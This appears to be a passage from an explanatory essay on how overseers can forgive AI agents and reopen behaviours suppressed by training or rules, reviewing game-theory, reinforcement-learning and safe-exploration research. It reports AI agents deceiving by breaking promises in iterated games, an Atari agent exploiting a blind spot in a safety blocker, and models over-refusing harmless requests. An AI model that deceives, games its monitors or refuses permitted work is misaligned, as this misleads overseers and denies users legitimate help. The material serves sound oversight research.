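A player can forgive up to one third of defections without giving the opponent a reason to defect. Let *g* be the chance of forgiving a defection. An opponent who defects once against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. When the opponent cooperates again in the next round, the player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the opponent then gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3 × (1 − *g*), which is at least 2 as long as *g* is at most one third. Constant defection is worthwhile only if *g* is above one half, so the limit of one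 third rules that out too.

With *g* at one third, an accident leads to two retaliatory defections on average before both players are cooperating again, assuming no further accidents. Over 100 rounds with a 1% error rate, players who use the same rule would average:

| Rule | Points per player per round |
|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 1.90 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.62 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one third of defections | 2.97 |

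The limit depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 6 points instead of 5, one defection would gain 3 points, as much as certain retaliation could take away. The player could then never safely forgive a defection. Likewise, an overseer can safely forgive less often when an agent gains a lot from one betrayal, or when losing some work hardly matters to the agent.

The calculation assumes that the other player cares about future rounds and responds to incentives. An agent that fails because of a software fault won't improve under threat, so the overseer should use the cost-benefit rule for re-tests instead. A player in this game also keeps seeing the other's moves while retaliating, but an overseer that has dropped an agent can forgive it only by giving it another task.

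### Experiments with AI agents

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested how a small language model, Gemma 3 12B, copes with mistakes in this game. Two copies of the model played 30 rounds, and the software reversed each choice with 10% probability, so the players couldn't tell whether a defection was intended. In one condition, they could also exchange messages. Prompts made each player neutral, benevolent or deceptive, and every pairing played 15 games in each condition.

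In one game without messages, two neutral players began by cooperating. One defected in round 6 to test the other, and after that their moves no longer matched, with one returning to cooperation while the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that its partner was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. Across all the games, neutral players who had reached mutual defection had a 0.09 probability of returning to cooperation without messages and 0.22 with them. If those chances stayed constant, the average wait would be about eleven rounds without messages and between four and five with them.

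Messages helped because neutral players mostly told the truth. They broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while deceptive players broke 84%. A deceptive player could claim, just as an honest one could, that its last defection was an accident. An overseer should therefore check an agent's explanations against what it does next, and give them less weight if it has broken earlier promises.

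In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games, the success of deception depended on whether the other players could refuse to cooperate with the deceiver alone. They could in the two-player game, and deceptive players died out in a simulation of long-run competition based on the results from games with messages. In another game, four players shared a resource that some of them had to maintain, and nobody could exclude a player who took without contributing. Allowing messages in this game raised the earnings of a single deceptive player among three benevolent ones from 3.76 to 7.13 points per round and lowered the others' average from 2.14 to 1.38. Readmitting an agent is less risky if the overseer can withdraw access from that agent alone than if the agent draws on a budget or database that everyone shares.

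A simple classifier trained on the deceptive players' written reasoning did no better than chance at identifying which promises they meant to keep. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated sincere promises from insincere ones perfectly, but only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, and the players had been instructed in their prompt to deceive. The result suggests that overseers with access to a model's internals might one day be able to tell accidents from betrayals, but it is far from a working test.

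An agent that gives something up may be more convincing than one that only sends messages. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents played a market game in which each chose a quantity. Each did best in the short run by choosing more than its fair share. The experimenters made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625 in round 6, and the other retaliated by choosing 5. In round 7 they made the first agent apologise by cutting its quantity to 2.5, and the other immediately returned to the cooperative level of 3.75. This was a single controlled demonstration, and a patient cheat might also accept one bad round to win back trust. But requiring such a sacrifice should still deter some cheats, because they can't repeat it as freely as a promise.

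*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people and language models found it hard to restore trust after a betrayal. Some of the variation in how readily models forgive may come from the wording of the prompts. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends keeping the game fixed while varying the players' descriptions, the instructions and the format of the memory. An evaluator who wants to know how readily an overseer forgives should do the same, since a result from one prompt may not hold with another.

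Software can also record betrayals that never happened. In the simulations for *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* and *The Butterfly Effect*, if the program can't read a model's answer after one retry, it records a defection. That keeps the experiment running, but the other player sees a defection when there was only a formatting error. An overseer that logs unreadable replies as failures will likewise distrust agents over formatting errors, so it should record those replies separately and ask again before counting them against the agent.

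## Reopening behaviours that training or a rule has shut off

When a model stops doing something useful, nobody appeals the way a banned user can, and often nobody decided that it should stop. Training can make a behaviour so rare that it is hardly ever scored again, and a written rule can forbid it altogether.

### How training suppresses a behaviour

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries out responses, a scorer rates them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model gets no score for a response it didn't produce. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The assistant can answer or refuse, and it has a numerical preference for each. A formula called *softmax* turns the gap between them into a probability *p* of answering.

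*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for softmax, the expected change in the preference for an action is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. The advantage is the action's score minus the model's average score. If the model answers with probability *p*, and answering scores 1 and refusing scores 0, the average is *p* and the advantage of answering is 1 − *p*. The expected update is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001, about 250 times smaller.

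The small average hides long stretches with no update at all. Many training methods draw a group of responses to the same prompt and compare their scores, so they learn nothing from a group in which every response scores the same. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used groups of 16. At that size, the figures are:

| Chance of answering | Expected update, compared with *p* = 0.5 | Groups of 16 with at least one answer |
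|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 1.6% |

Suppose that early in training a faulty scorer marks down every answer containing the word "kill", until the assistant gives such an answer only once in a thousand attempts. The developers then have little chance of noticing the fault, because the scorer rarely receives an answer that would reveal it. If they do fix it, recovery in this two-action case takes as many expected updates as the decline did. Recovery can take far longer in other problems. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) cites a proof that escaping a bad choice can take exponential time even when the software computes every update exactly.

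Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, call this condition *sub-optimal policy saturation*. They point out that random variation in the updates vanishes along with their average, so the model can't drift out of the bad choice by luck. Saturation can also occur when the world changes after a model has settled on what was then the best action.

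A behaviour can disappear without ever getting a bad score. If two responses are equally good, the one the model happens to produce more often early on gets more reinforcement and so becomes even more frequent. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that this can continue until one response almost completely replaces the other. Softmax keeps the other response's probability above zero, but a training run has a limited number of attempts, so a rare enough response may never come up.

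### Entropy collapse

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes *entropy collapse* as a large fall in entropy during training, to a very low level. In one run logged in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall is equivalent to the less likely of two options dropping from a probability of about 4.7% to 1.3%.

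Low entropy is a warning sign, but it doesn't show which behaviours have gone or whether they were worth keeping. d'Aliberti and colleagues built puzzles with several correct solutions and software that recognises each one. In 14 of 15 comparisons, a three-billion-parameter model spread its correct answers over fewer kinds of solution after training. On one set of 128 Python problems, the model solved 73 in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. Asking a finished model the same question more times recovers little of this variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph in one test correctly, but eight attempts at a graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

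A model may still be capable of a behaviour that it rarely produces unprompted after training. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studied a number puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. For solution types that the trained model seldom started, it completed 1.8% unaided and 21% when given the first number and operation. The model at step 50 completed only 11% when given the same start. Training had improved the model's arithmetic but narrowed its choice of first moves. A developer who measures only what a model does unprompted could therefore wrongly conclude that it has lost an ability.

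### Remedies for lost exploration

The simplest remedy is to reward entropy, but a bonus of fixed size isn't enough to prevent collapse, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that directly maximising entropy made training unstable. Sampling at a higher temperature only postpones the collapse, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that a more random model doesn't necessarily try the rare behaviour that matters and may produce nonsense instead. Drawing more attempts per prompt does help, but each attempt takes more compute.

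Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving away from a fixed reference version (*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, 2026). This protects behaviours that the reference version already shows often, but does little for rarer ones. This is because the update multiplies a response's original probability, so a rewarded response that started out very rare tends to stay rare (*SAGE*, 2026).

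d'Aliberti and colleagues store one correct example of each kind of solution when it first appears, then keep training on all the stored kinds equally. A solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a hundred times. In their smallest model, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 90% compared with a standard method, and nearly doubled the effective number of solution types. For a designer, the method has the advantage that a good behaviour no longer has to reappear by chance to stay in use. However, it can't preserve anything that sampling never found, and the correct answers came from software checks that don't exist for most questions of conduct.

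### When a safe fallback takes over

Training an overseer or an agent to be cautious can cause a similar collapse. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small network a maze with a goal worth 1 point and an easily reached safe square worth 0.4. Hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. Two standard training methods soon taught the network to go to the safe square every time. With one of the methods, this happened whenever the safe square was worth 0.3 or more in the tests, but when it was worth 0.1, the network almost entirely stopped going there.

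Suppose an agent currently reaches a goal worth 1 point in 20% of attempts but could reach it in 90% with practice. Trying for the goal earns 0.2 points on average and choosing a safe fallback square earns 0.4, so training favours the fallback. The agent then stops trying for the goal and never gets the practice. Arora and colleagues found that standard training could work if the reward for the fallback stayed below the agent's current success rate.

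Their own method replaces the expected score with

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

where *c* sets how strongly the developer prefers a fallback to an error. The logarithm removes the factor that makes rare actions so hard to recover. In the two-action case, the slope of log *p* is 1 − *p* instead of *p*(1 − *p*), so the pull towards a good action that has become rare is close to its maximum. The training software still has to estimate this pull from actual attempts, and it needs at least one success among them.

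In the game Minesweeper, a language model trained this way with *c* at 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. A standard method with the same fallback reward produced a model that never hit a mine and never won. Entropy bonuses did not help in the maze. Arora and colleagues used small models on tasks with clear outcomes, and did not test coding agents or long assignments.

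### Refusals of harmless requests

*Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is the most visible case of safety training shutting off a behaviour by accident. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the source of the Python question, explains that training a model more strongly to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that share words with them.

Over-refusal benchmarks give a model harmless requests that look harmful and count how many it refuses. They usually also report the share of harmful requests the model refuses, because otherwise a model that refused nothing would get a perfect score. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares methods on both rates. Another model often counts the refusals. The one in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses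 on a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a response that rejects even safe related requests or ends the conversation.

Recent models can refuse harmless requests at high rates. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The rates changed with the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model), but telling a model to scrutinise requests more closely didn't always make it refuse more. Text models may behave differently. Claude Fable 5's safeguards appear to have blocked about 40% of one set of the science questions discussed earlier when the model launched. Both tests use requests that are likely to trigger a refusal, so neither measures the refusal rate in ordinary use.

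These benchmarks measure whether a model's responses conflict with the benchmark's labels. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to judge whether a response was an unwarranted denial, but the instructions already state that the request is harmless. GPT-5.1 can recognise a refusal, but this setup doesn't test the harder question of whether the request was safe. That is fine for the Python question, but the label on a question about growing bacteria may be wrong.

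Most reported reductions in refused or diverted queries come from changed rules. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* changes the training score on harmless prompts to the average of a helpfulness rating and a rating that penalises refusals. Anthropic diverted fewer biology queries after it took expert advice and gave its classifier new rules. Expert advice is a kind of evidence, but neither change relied on records of what users did with the answers.

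Changing the rule is enough when people already know the request is harmless. Refusing such a request resembles the Discord bans that stayed in place after staff had cleared the users. If nobody knows how often answers to a type of question lead to harm, changing the score only changes how much risk the developer accepts.

### A prohibition or a strong prior

A designer who writes a rule must decide whether evidence may ever overturn it. A *prohibition* is an exclusion that no later evidence can lift. The alternative is a strong *prior*, a starting belief that takes a lot of evidence to change. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two in a model of an agent that runs as many copies. In each round, every copy either completes a task or follows a rule that forbids the task. Humans reward one of the two actions, the same one for all copies. The copies that chose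 it multiply, and the others disappear.

The agent learns by counting how often humans have rewarded the forbidden action. If they have rewarded it in *k* of *n* rounds, a share (α + *k*)/(α + β + *n*) of the copies takes it in the next round. The prior, Beta(α, β), sets α and β, which act like counts of cases the agent has already seen for and against the action. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), half the copies take the forbidden action at the start, while with Beta(1, 10,000) about one in 10,000 do.

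Brennan and colleagues also consider a prior that is 99% certain that humans never reward the action and otherwise uniform. The first reward for the action removes that certainty, and the agent then learns as quickly as it would from a uniform prior. Their results for 139 rounds are:

| Starting belief | Violations expected if humans never reward the action | 100 copies survive if one violation ends the deployment | 100 copies survive if humans reward the action 5% of the time |
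|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99% certain | 0.010 | 37% | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The first column of results counts violations by one randomly chosen copy per round, and the second also assumes that humans never reward the action. If the rule is right and a few violations are tolerable, the strong prior is almost as good as a prohibition. If the rule is wrong and humans reward the action 5% of the time, the prohibition eliminates every copy after 20 rounds on average. The strong prior does little better with 100 copies, because usually none of them takes the action when humans first reward it.

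A strong prior is also slow to change. After 1,000 rounds with 50 rewards for the action, the share of copies taking it under Beta(1, 10,000) is still below 0.5%, although the best share is 5%. The 99%-certain belief adapts much faster after a contrary case. Among deployments that survive the first reward for the forbidden action, 97.5% with this belief survive the remaining rounds, compared with 0.6% with Beta(1, 10,000).

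Two assumptions limit how far these figures can guide an overseer's designer. One is that selection is all-or-nothing, so a single mistake eliminates a copy's whole line. A company whose assistant wrongly refuses one request in twenty loses some customers, but it doesn't go out of business at the first mistake. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that wrongly refuse keep half their offspring, while violators still lose all of theirs, the best plan is to take the action only if humans reward it more than half the time.

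This allows a provisional ban, in which the agent rules out the action while the evidence is against it and permits it once the balance changes. With a uniform prior and 100 cases against the action, the ban would last until there were more than 100 cases in favour.

The other assumption, which matters more here, is that the learner is shown in every round which action humans rewarded, whichever action it took. One of the two actions is always right, so when a copy follows the rule and gets no reward, the missing reward shows that the forbidden action would have earned one. The feedback therefore covers both actions, whereas a real overseer's feedback is usually one-sided.

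In the model, evidence that the rule is wrong arrives about once in 20 rounds. Suppose instead that a single agent with a strong prior, Beta(1, 10,000), learned only from taking the forbidden action itself. It would take the action about once in 10,000 rounds and be rewarded in one of 20 attempts, so the first favourable case would arrive after roughly 200,000 rounds. Unless someone outside the agent supplies re-tests, the rule is then almost a prohibition in practice, even though evidence can in principle revise it.

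An agent can also abandon a revisable rule when it shouldn't. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that has seen humans reward the rule 100 times and then trains in a *sandbox*, a test environment that here scores only whether the agent completes its task. With a uniform prior, a first violation becomes more likely than not within 12 sandbox rounds, and after 100 rounds half the copies break the rule. With a Beta(1, 10,000) prior, reaching the same two points takes 119 rounds and about 10,100 rounds. The counting rule gives an automated score the same weight as a human judgement, so a designer should restrict which sources can reopen a behaviour.

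Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibitions in specific situations where the designer is sure of the rule, and learning where human judgements are uncertain or may change. If a single violation would do irreversible harm, even 0.014 expected violations may be too many, and the designer needs stronger guarantees.

### Steps for reopening a behaviour

The work starts with a list of suppressed behaviours and the evidence for suppressing each one. Written rules are easy to collect. Developers can find behaviours that nobody chose to remove by running the current model and saved earlier versions on the same harmless prompts and looking for responses that have become much rarer. Each entry should record what shut the behaviour off, how many cases supported the decision (for some entries this will be zero), who or what scored them, and when.

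Next, reviewers score examples again. They can use stored responses from before the exclusion or run new ones in a simulation where mistakes hurt nobody. The reviewers shouldn't know the original verdicts, and the set should include harmful examples that resemble the harmless ones. A scorer from the same family as the first may repeat its mistakes, as with second reviewers of banned accounts. For a company's customer-service agent, the results might look like this, with invented figures:

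| Behaviour | Evidence behind the exclusion | New evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how to kill a computer process | None, because refusals spread from training on violent requests | 300 of 300 stored answers harmless | Reopen |
| Quoting prices in foreign currencies | 9 of 50 quotes wrong, with an older model | 0 of 300 wrong in simulation | Reopen for small orders |
| Paying refunds without approval | 12 of 200 refunds went to swindlers | 11 of 180 in simulation | Keep closed |
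| Discussing drug doses | A rule from before launch, with no cases | Reviewers disagree about 40 of 150 answers | Keep closed and consult specialists |

The company reopens a behaviour only where the new evidence differs from the old. The refund results are practically the same as before, so the company has no reason to try again. If managers want automatic refunds because they have decided to accept the losses, the company should list this as a changed rule, since the error rate hasn't changed. As with repeated probation, the company should combine the results of all attempts.

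Even with no errors in 300 independent examples, the true error rate could still be about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for wrong prices on small orders, which the company can refund, but not for wrong drug doses.

Correcting the rule or the scorer may not bring the behaviour back. If the model answers the Python question once in a thousand attempts, more than 98% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no answer for the corrected scorer to reward. The developers can add the approved stored answers to the training data, as d'Aliberti and colleagues did with rare solutions. Before release, they should measure how often the model refuses harmless and harmful requests that they kept out of training. If the model has also begun to answer harmful requests, they should withdraw the update and look for training examples that separate harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly.

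## Re-testing when one failure cannot be undone

In most of the earlier examples, the overseer can repair the damage from a failed re-test. If a released payment turns out to be fraudulent, the bank refunds the cardholder. But an agent might delete the only copy of a database, or a customer might die after following a wrong answer about a medicine. The cost-benefit rule is little help in these cases, because nobody can put a sensible figure on the harm.

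Repeating the test increases the danger. An option with a 1% chance of disaster on each trial has a 63% chance of causing one within 100 trials. Some of the schedules described earlier guarantee that the overseer will learn the truth because they never stop testing, but with such an option they would eventually cause a disaster.

### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turn this objection into a theorem. They consider an agent that picks actions and receives rewards in an unknown environment that never restarts. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment a computer program could describe, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard is forgiving, because an agent that falls into a trap still meets it if it eventually does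 as well as the trap allows.

Even so, the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button three times with bad results and decides never to press it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a fourth press. Because the agent must do well in that environment too, it has to press the button a fourth time, and the same argument applies to a fifth. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will repeat every computable course of action without end, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

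So any event the agent can cause will eventually happen, unless the agent loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' term, incapacitated. The theorem also applies to other events, such as a patient's death.

The proof assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It also assumes that the agent isn't already on course for near-maximal rewards forever, since it could then safely stop exploring. A real overseer usually knows enough that the first assumption doesn't hold. For example, its designer can tell it that deleting the backups will never bring a great reward. The theorem therefore allows some exploration, but a designer can't demand that an overseer correct every possible mistake in every possible world.

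A learner that weighs the value of each trial may stop in time but, like Rothschild's seller, can then miss something good. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns nothing at first, and may either stay that way forever or start earning 1 at every step from some unknown date. The learner initially thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, so an early trial is worthwhile. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever earn anything falls to 1 in 103, and another trial would give up more than it is expected to gain. The learner therefore stops trying the action, and won't find out if it starts earning 1 at step 150. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a learner to stop exploring when exploration is dangerous, even though this can produce a permanent exclusion error.

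### When the overseer can abstain

Leaving an option blocked is often a safe default for an overseer. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that receives one case per round and either follows an existing policy or abstains. If it abstains, it scores 0 and learns nothing about how the policy would have done. Following the policy scores at most 1, with no lower limit. The policy does well on the most familiar cases, and its score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between cases.

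The first of two negative results that Liaw and Plaut prove is about agents that explore without checking how unfamiliar a case is. If very unfamiliar cases are so common that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone. This result depends on extreme cases being fairly common, because with a finite average distance, the expected loss from one trial would also be finite.

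The second result shows that caution may not be enough. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 cases, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar, and *L* is 1. Acting might score 1 every time or −999 every time, and the agent can't tell which. It may lose 999 points if it acts even once, or miss out on 1,000 if it never acts. When the two possibilities are equally likely, it loses about 500 points on average whatever it does. An overseer in this position can't safely find out whether its exclusion is wrong without outside information.

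Liaw and Plaut's own method can learn when some cases are familiar. It draws a boundary around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it sorts cases into small groups and acts on each group until the evidence shows that acting does harm, then abstains on that group permanently. If the cases are independent and their distribution never changes, the average loss per case falls towards zero.

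The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Even when a single feature describes each case and the formula's constants are set to 1, the guaranteed limit is no better than always abstaining until the agent has seen about 24 million cases. The boundary also moves outwards if the agent expects to make more decisions. Its radius is 6.9 for 1,000 decisions and 13.8 for a million, because an agent with a longer future has more time to make up for a bad mistake. That reasoning suits losses of money but not a death. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable if the agent continues for long enough.

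### Asking a person

In early experiments, a person watched every move. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari video games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic. For the first four and a half hours, a person blocked each catastrophic move and substituted a safe one. The researchers then trained a classifier, the "blocker", to imitate the person and take over.

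The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of the blocker had failed badly. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to score more by dying in one corner of the screen, where the blocker didn't recognise the danger, and replaying the first level.

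Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. An agent that forgets in this way needs a permanent block, because otherwise it has to keep causing the harm to remember to avoid it.

The person's time was the main obstacle. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to check each frame, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 such examples. That comes to about four and a half hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one in only 100,000 frames, the same examples would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. They also set the blocker to block too much rather than too little,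 and once the person has left, nothing corrects it when it wrongly blocks safe moves. They didn't report how many safe moves it blocked.

Cohen and colleagues later examined when an agent can safely ask for help only some of the time. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks less and less often. They note that blocking, as in the Atari experiments, is better when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. But a pilot who avoids a fatal sequence of actions by never flying that way might not recognise the danger if an agent began the sequence.

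*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent that asks too rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of case, each with its own right answer, and the agent asks about only 1,000 of them. It guesses on the rest and gets half of them wrong. Each wrong answer has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million decisions the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

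The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for what the mentor would do and gives more weight to those that have predicted the mentor well. It occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks when the mentor has not taken the action the agent is about to take in any earlier case that is close enough to the current one. As the run gets longer, the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of cases the agent refers both approach zero.

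That share falls slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee allows a share of about 10% over a million cases when one feature describes each case, and 53% when five do. The agent also needs to know which set of rules the mentor's behaviour comes from, and an action that is safe in one case must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor, so the mentor must almost never cause a catastrophe.

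*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where an action can permanently close off later choices. The paper describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them can do no better than guess. If the agent can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations, its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this standard compares the agent with what the mentor would have achieved from the start, so an agent that falls into a trap fails.

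A mentor can also keep a wrongful exclusion in place. If a company's safety officer mistakenly believes a procedure is dangerous, an agent that copies the officer will never use it. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that avoids this problem in a simpler setting, but only if the mentor never does anything unsafe and has some chance of choosing the best action. The designer should therefore ask a mentor who did not make the original exclusion.

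### Expanding from options known to be safe

An overseer can also start with options it knows are safe and test the options most similar to them. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) describe a version of this method, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They tried it on film recommendations and on choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain.

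Take a robot arm that works near people and has a stiffness setting from 0 to 100. The overseer allows only 60. The arm's safety margin must never fall below zero, and engineers know that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per point on the scale. Tests at 60 show a margin of at least 5, so every setting up to 70 must be safe. The overseer can then test at 70, and so on:

| Setting tested | Margin is at least | Safe up to |
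|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 70 |
| 70 | 3 | 76 |
| 76 | 1 | 78 |
| 78 | 0.5 | 79 |

Suppose the arm is unstable between 80 and 90 but stable again above 90. The steps get shorter and never pass 80, so the overseer never learns that 95 is safe. Measurement error shrinks the reachable range further. If the true margin at 78 is 0.5 and the overseer can measure it only to within 0.5, it can't rule out a margin of zero, so it can't go beyond 78. Sui and colleagues point out that no method with the same starting options, smoothness limit and measurement accuracy could establish that options beyond this range are safe.

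Within the range, SafeOpt tests the most uncertain of the options that might be the best or might reveal new safe ones. With a probability set by the designer, say 95%, every option it tests is safe and it eventually finds one close to the best in reach. This requires at least one safe starting option, a limit on how fast safety can change from one option to the next, and a limit on a mathematical measure of how irregular the safety function is.

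The last requirement is a serious problem in practice. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers cannot currently derive this limit from what they normally know about a machine. They add that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the proper uncertainty formula with a rule of thumb, which removes the guarantee. A longer paper on the same work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), reports that setting the limit too low can easily lead to unsafe tests, and setting it too high can stop exploration altogether.

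The smoothness limit in the robot example involves the same trade-off. If engineers wrongly assumed that the margin changes by at most 0.1 per point, the first test would appear to show that every setting up to 100 is safe, including the unstable ones. If they assumed 2 per point, the test would show nothing beyond 62.5 to be safe, so an arm adjustable only in steps of five would stay at 60 permanently. Fiedler and colleagues' alternative relies only on a smoothness limit and a limit on measurement noise, because engineers can often work these out from physics or detailed simulations.

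More recent methods relax some of the requirements. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the limit on irregularity from data and still proves safety. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still need a safe starting option, and the first of these two guarantees finding only the best option it can reach from there.

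The overseer of a moving robot also has to consider whether the robot can get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) lets the robot enter a place only if the robot can reach it safely and return. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the idea to robots whose moves have partly random results.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can cross the gap between separate safe regions. It starts the machine in a safe state, tries an unproven setting, and switches to a proven backup setting if the machine nears a state from which it couldn't recover. The overseer could try stiffness 95 this way and go back to 60 at the first sign of trouble. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds the best safe setting anywhere on the scale, and they tested it on a real pendulum. It works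 only if the overseer can see trouble coming and act in time, so it suits a robot arm, which usually gives some warning, better than the publication of a secret, which gives none.

### Testing without live exposure

If live trials are too dangerous, the overseer can gather evidence indirectly:

| Indirect re-test | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the option behaves in a model of the world | Events and human reactions that the model leaves out |
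| Sandbox | What the real program or agent does with copied data | Behaviour that starts after the test or depends on live systems |
| Stored cases | How the option would have handled past requests | New kinds of request, and what people do with the answers |
| Limited permissions | How the option behaves in live use without its most dangerous powers | What it does once it has those powers |

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee safety in use. Saunders and colleagues considered it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and these are often the tasks where safety matters most. Plaut and colleagues (2025) argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that no laboratory test included, where its behaviour may be unpredictable.

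After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If people used the behaviour a million times a year, that would mean 10,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the overseer would need about three million clean tests, and even those would give no evidence about conditions the tests left out.

Some failures also occur only after a delay. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) ran random programs for a fixed number of steps to see whether they performed a forbidden operation. Among unsafe programs 24 instructions long, an eight-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer tests work well on random programs, but a program's author can delay the harm for as long as they like. One of Pérez-Acle's programs checked square numbers in turn and performed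 the forbidden operation when it reached a million, at step 1,001, so a 1,000-step test would have missed it.

Limited permissions are most useful when the overseer can separate the irreversible step from the rest. For instance, an agent could move files to a folder that the software empties after 30 days, instead of deleting them. Engineers can then see which files the agent would have deleted and restore any it chose wrongly. If there is no such step, as when an agent gives someone medical advice, limiting its permissions won't make the test safe.

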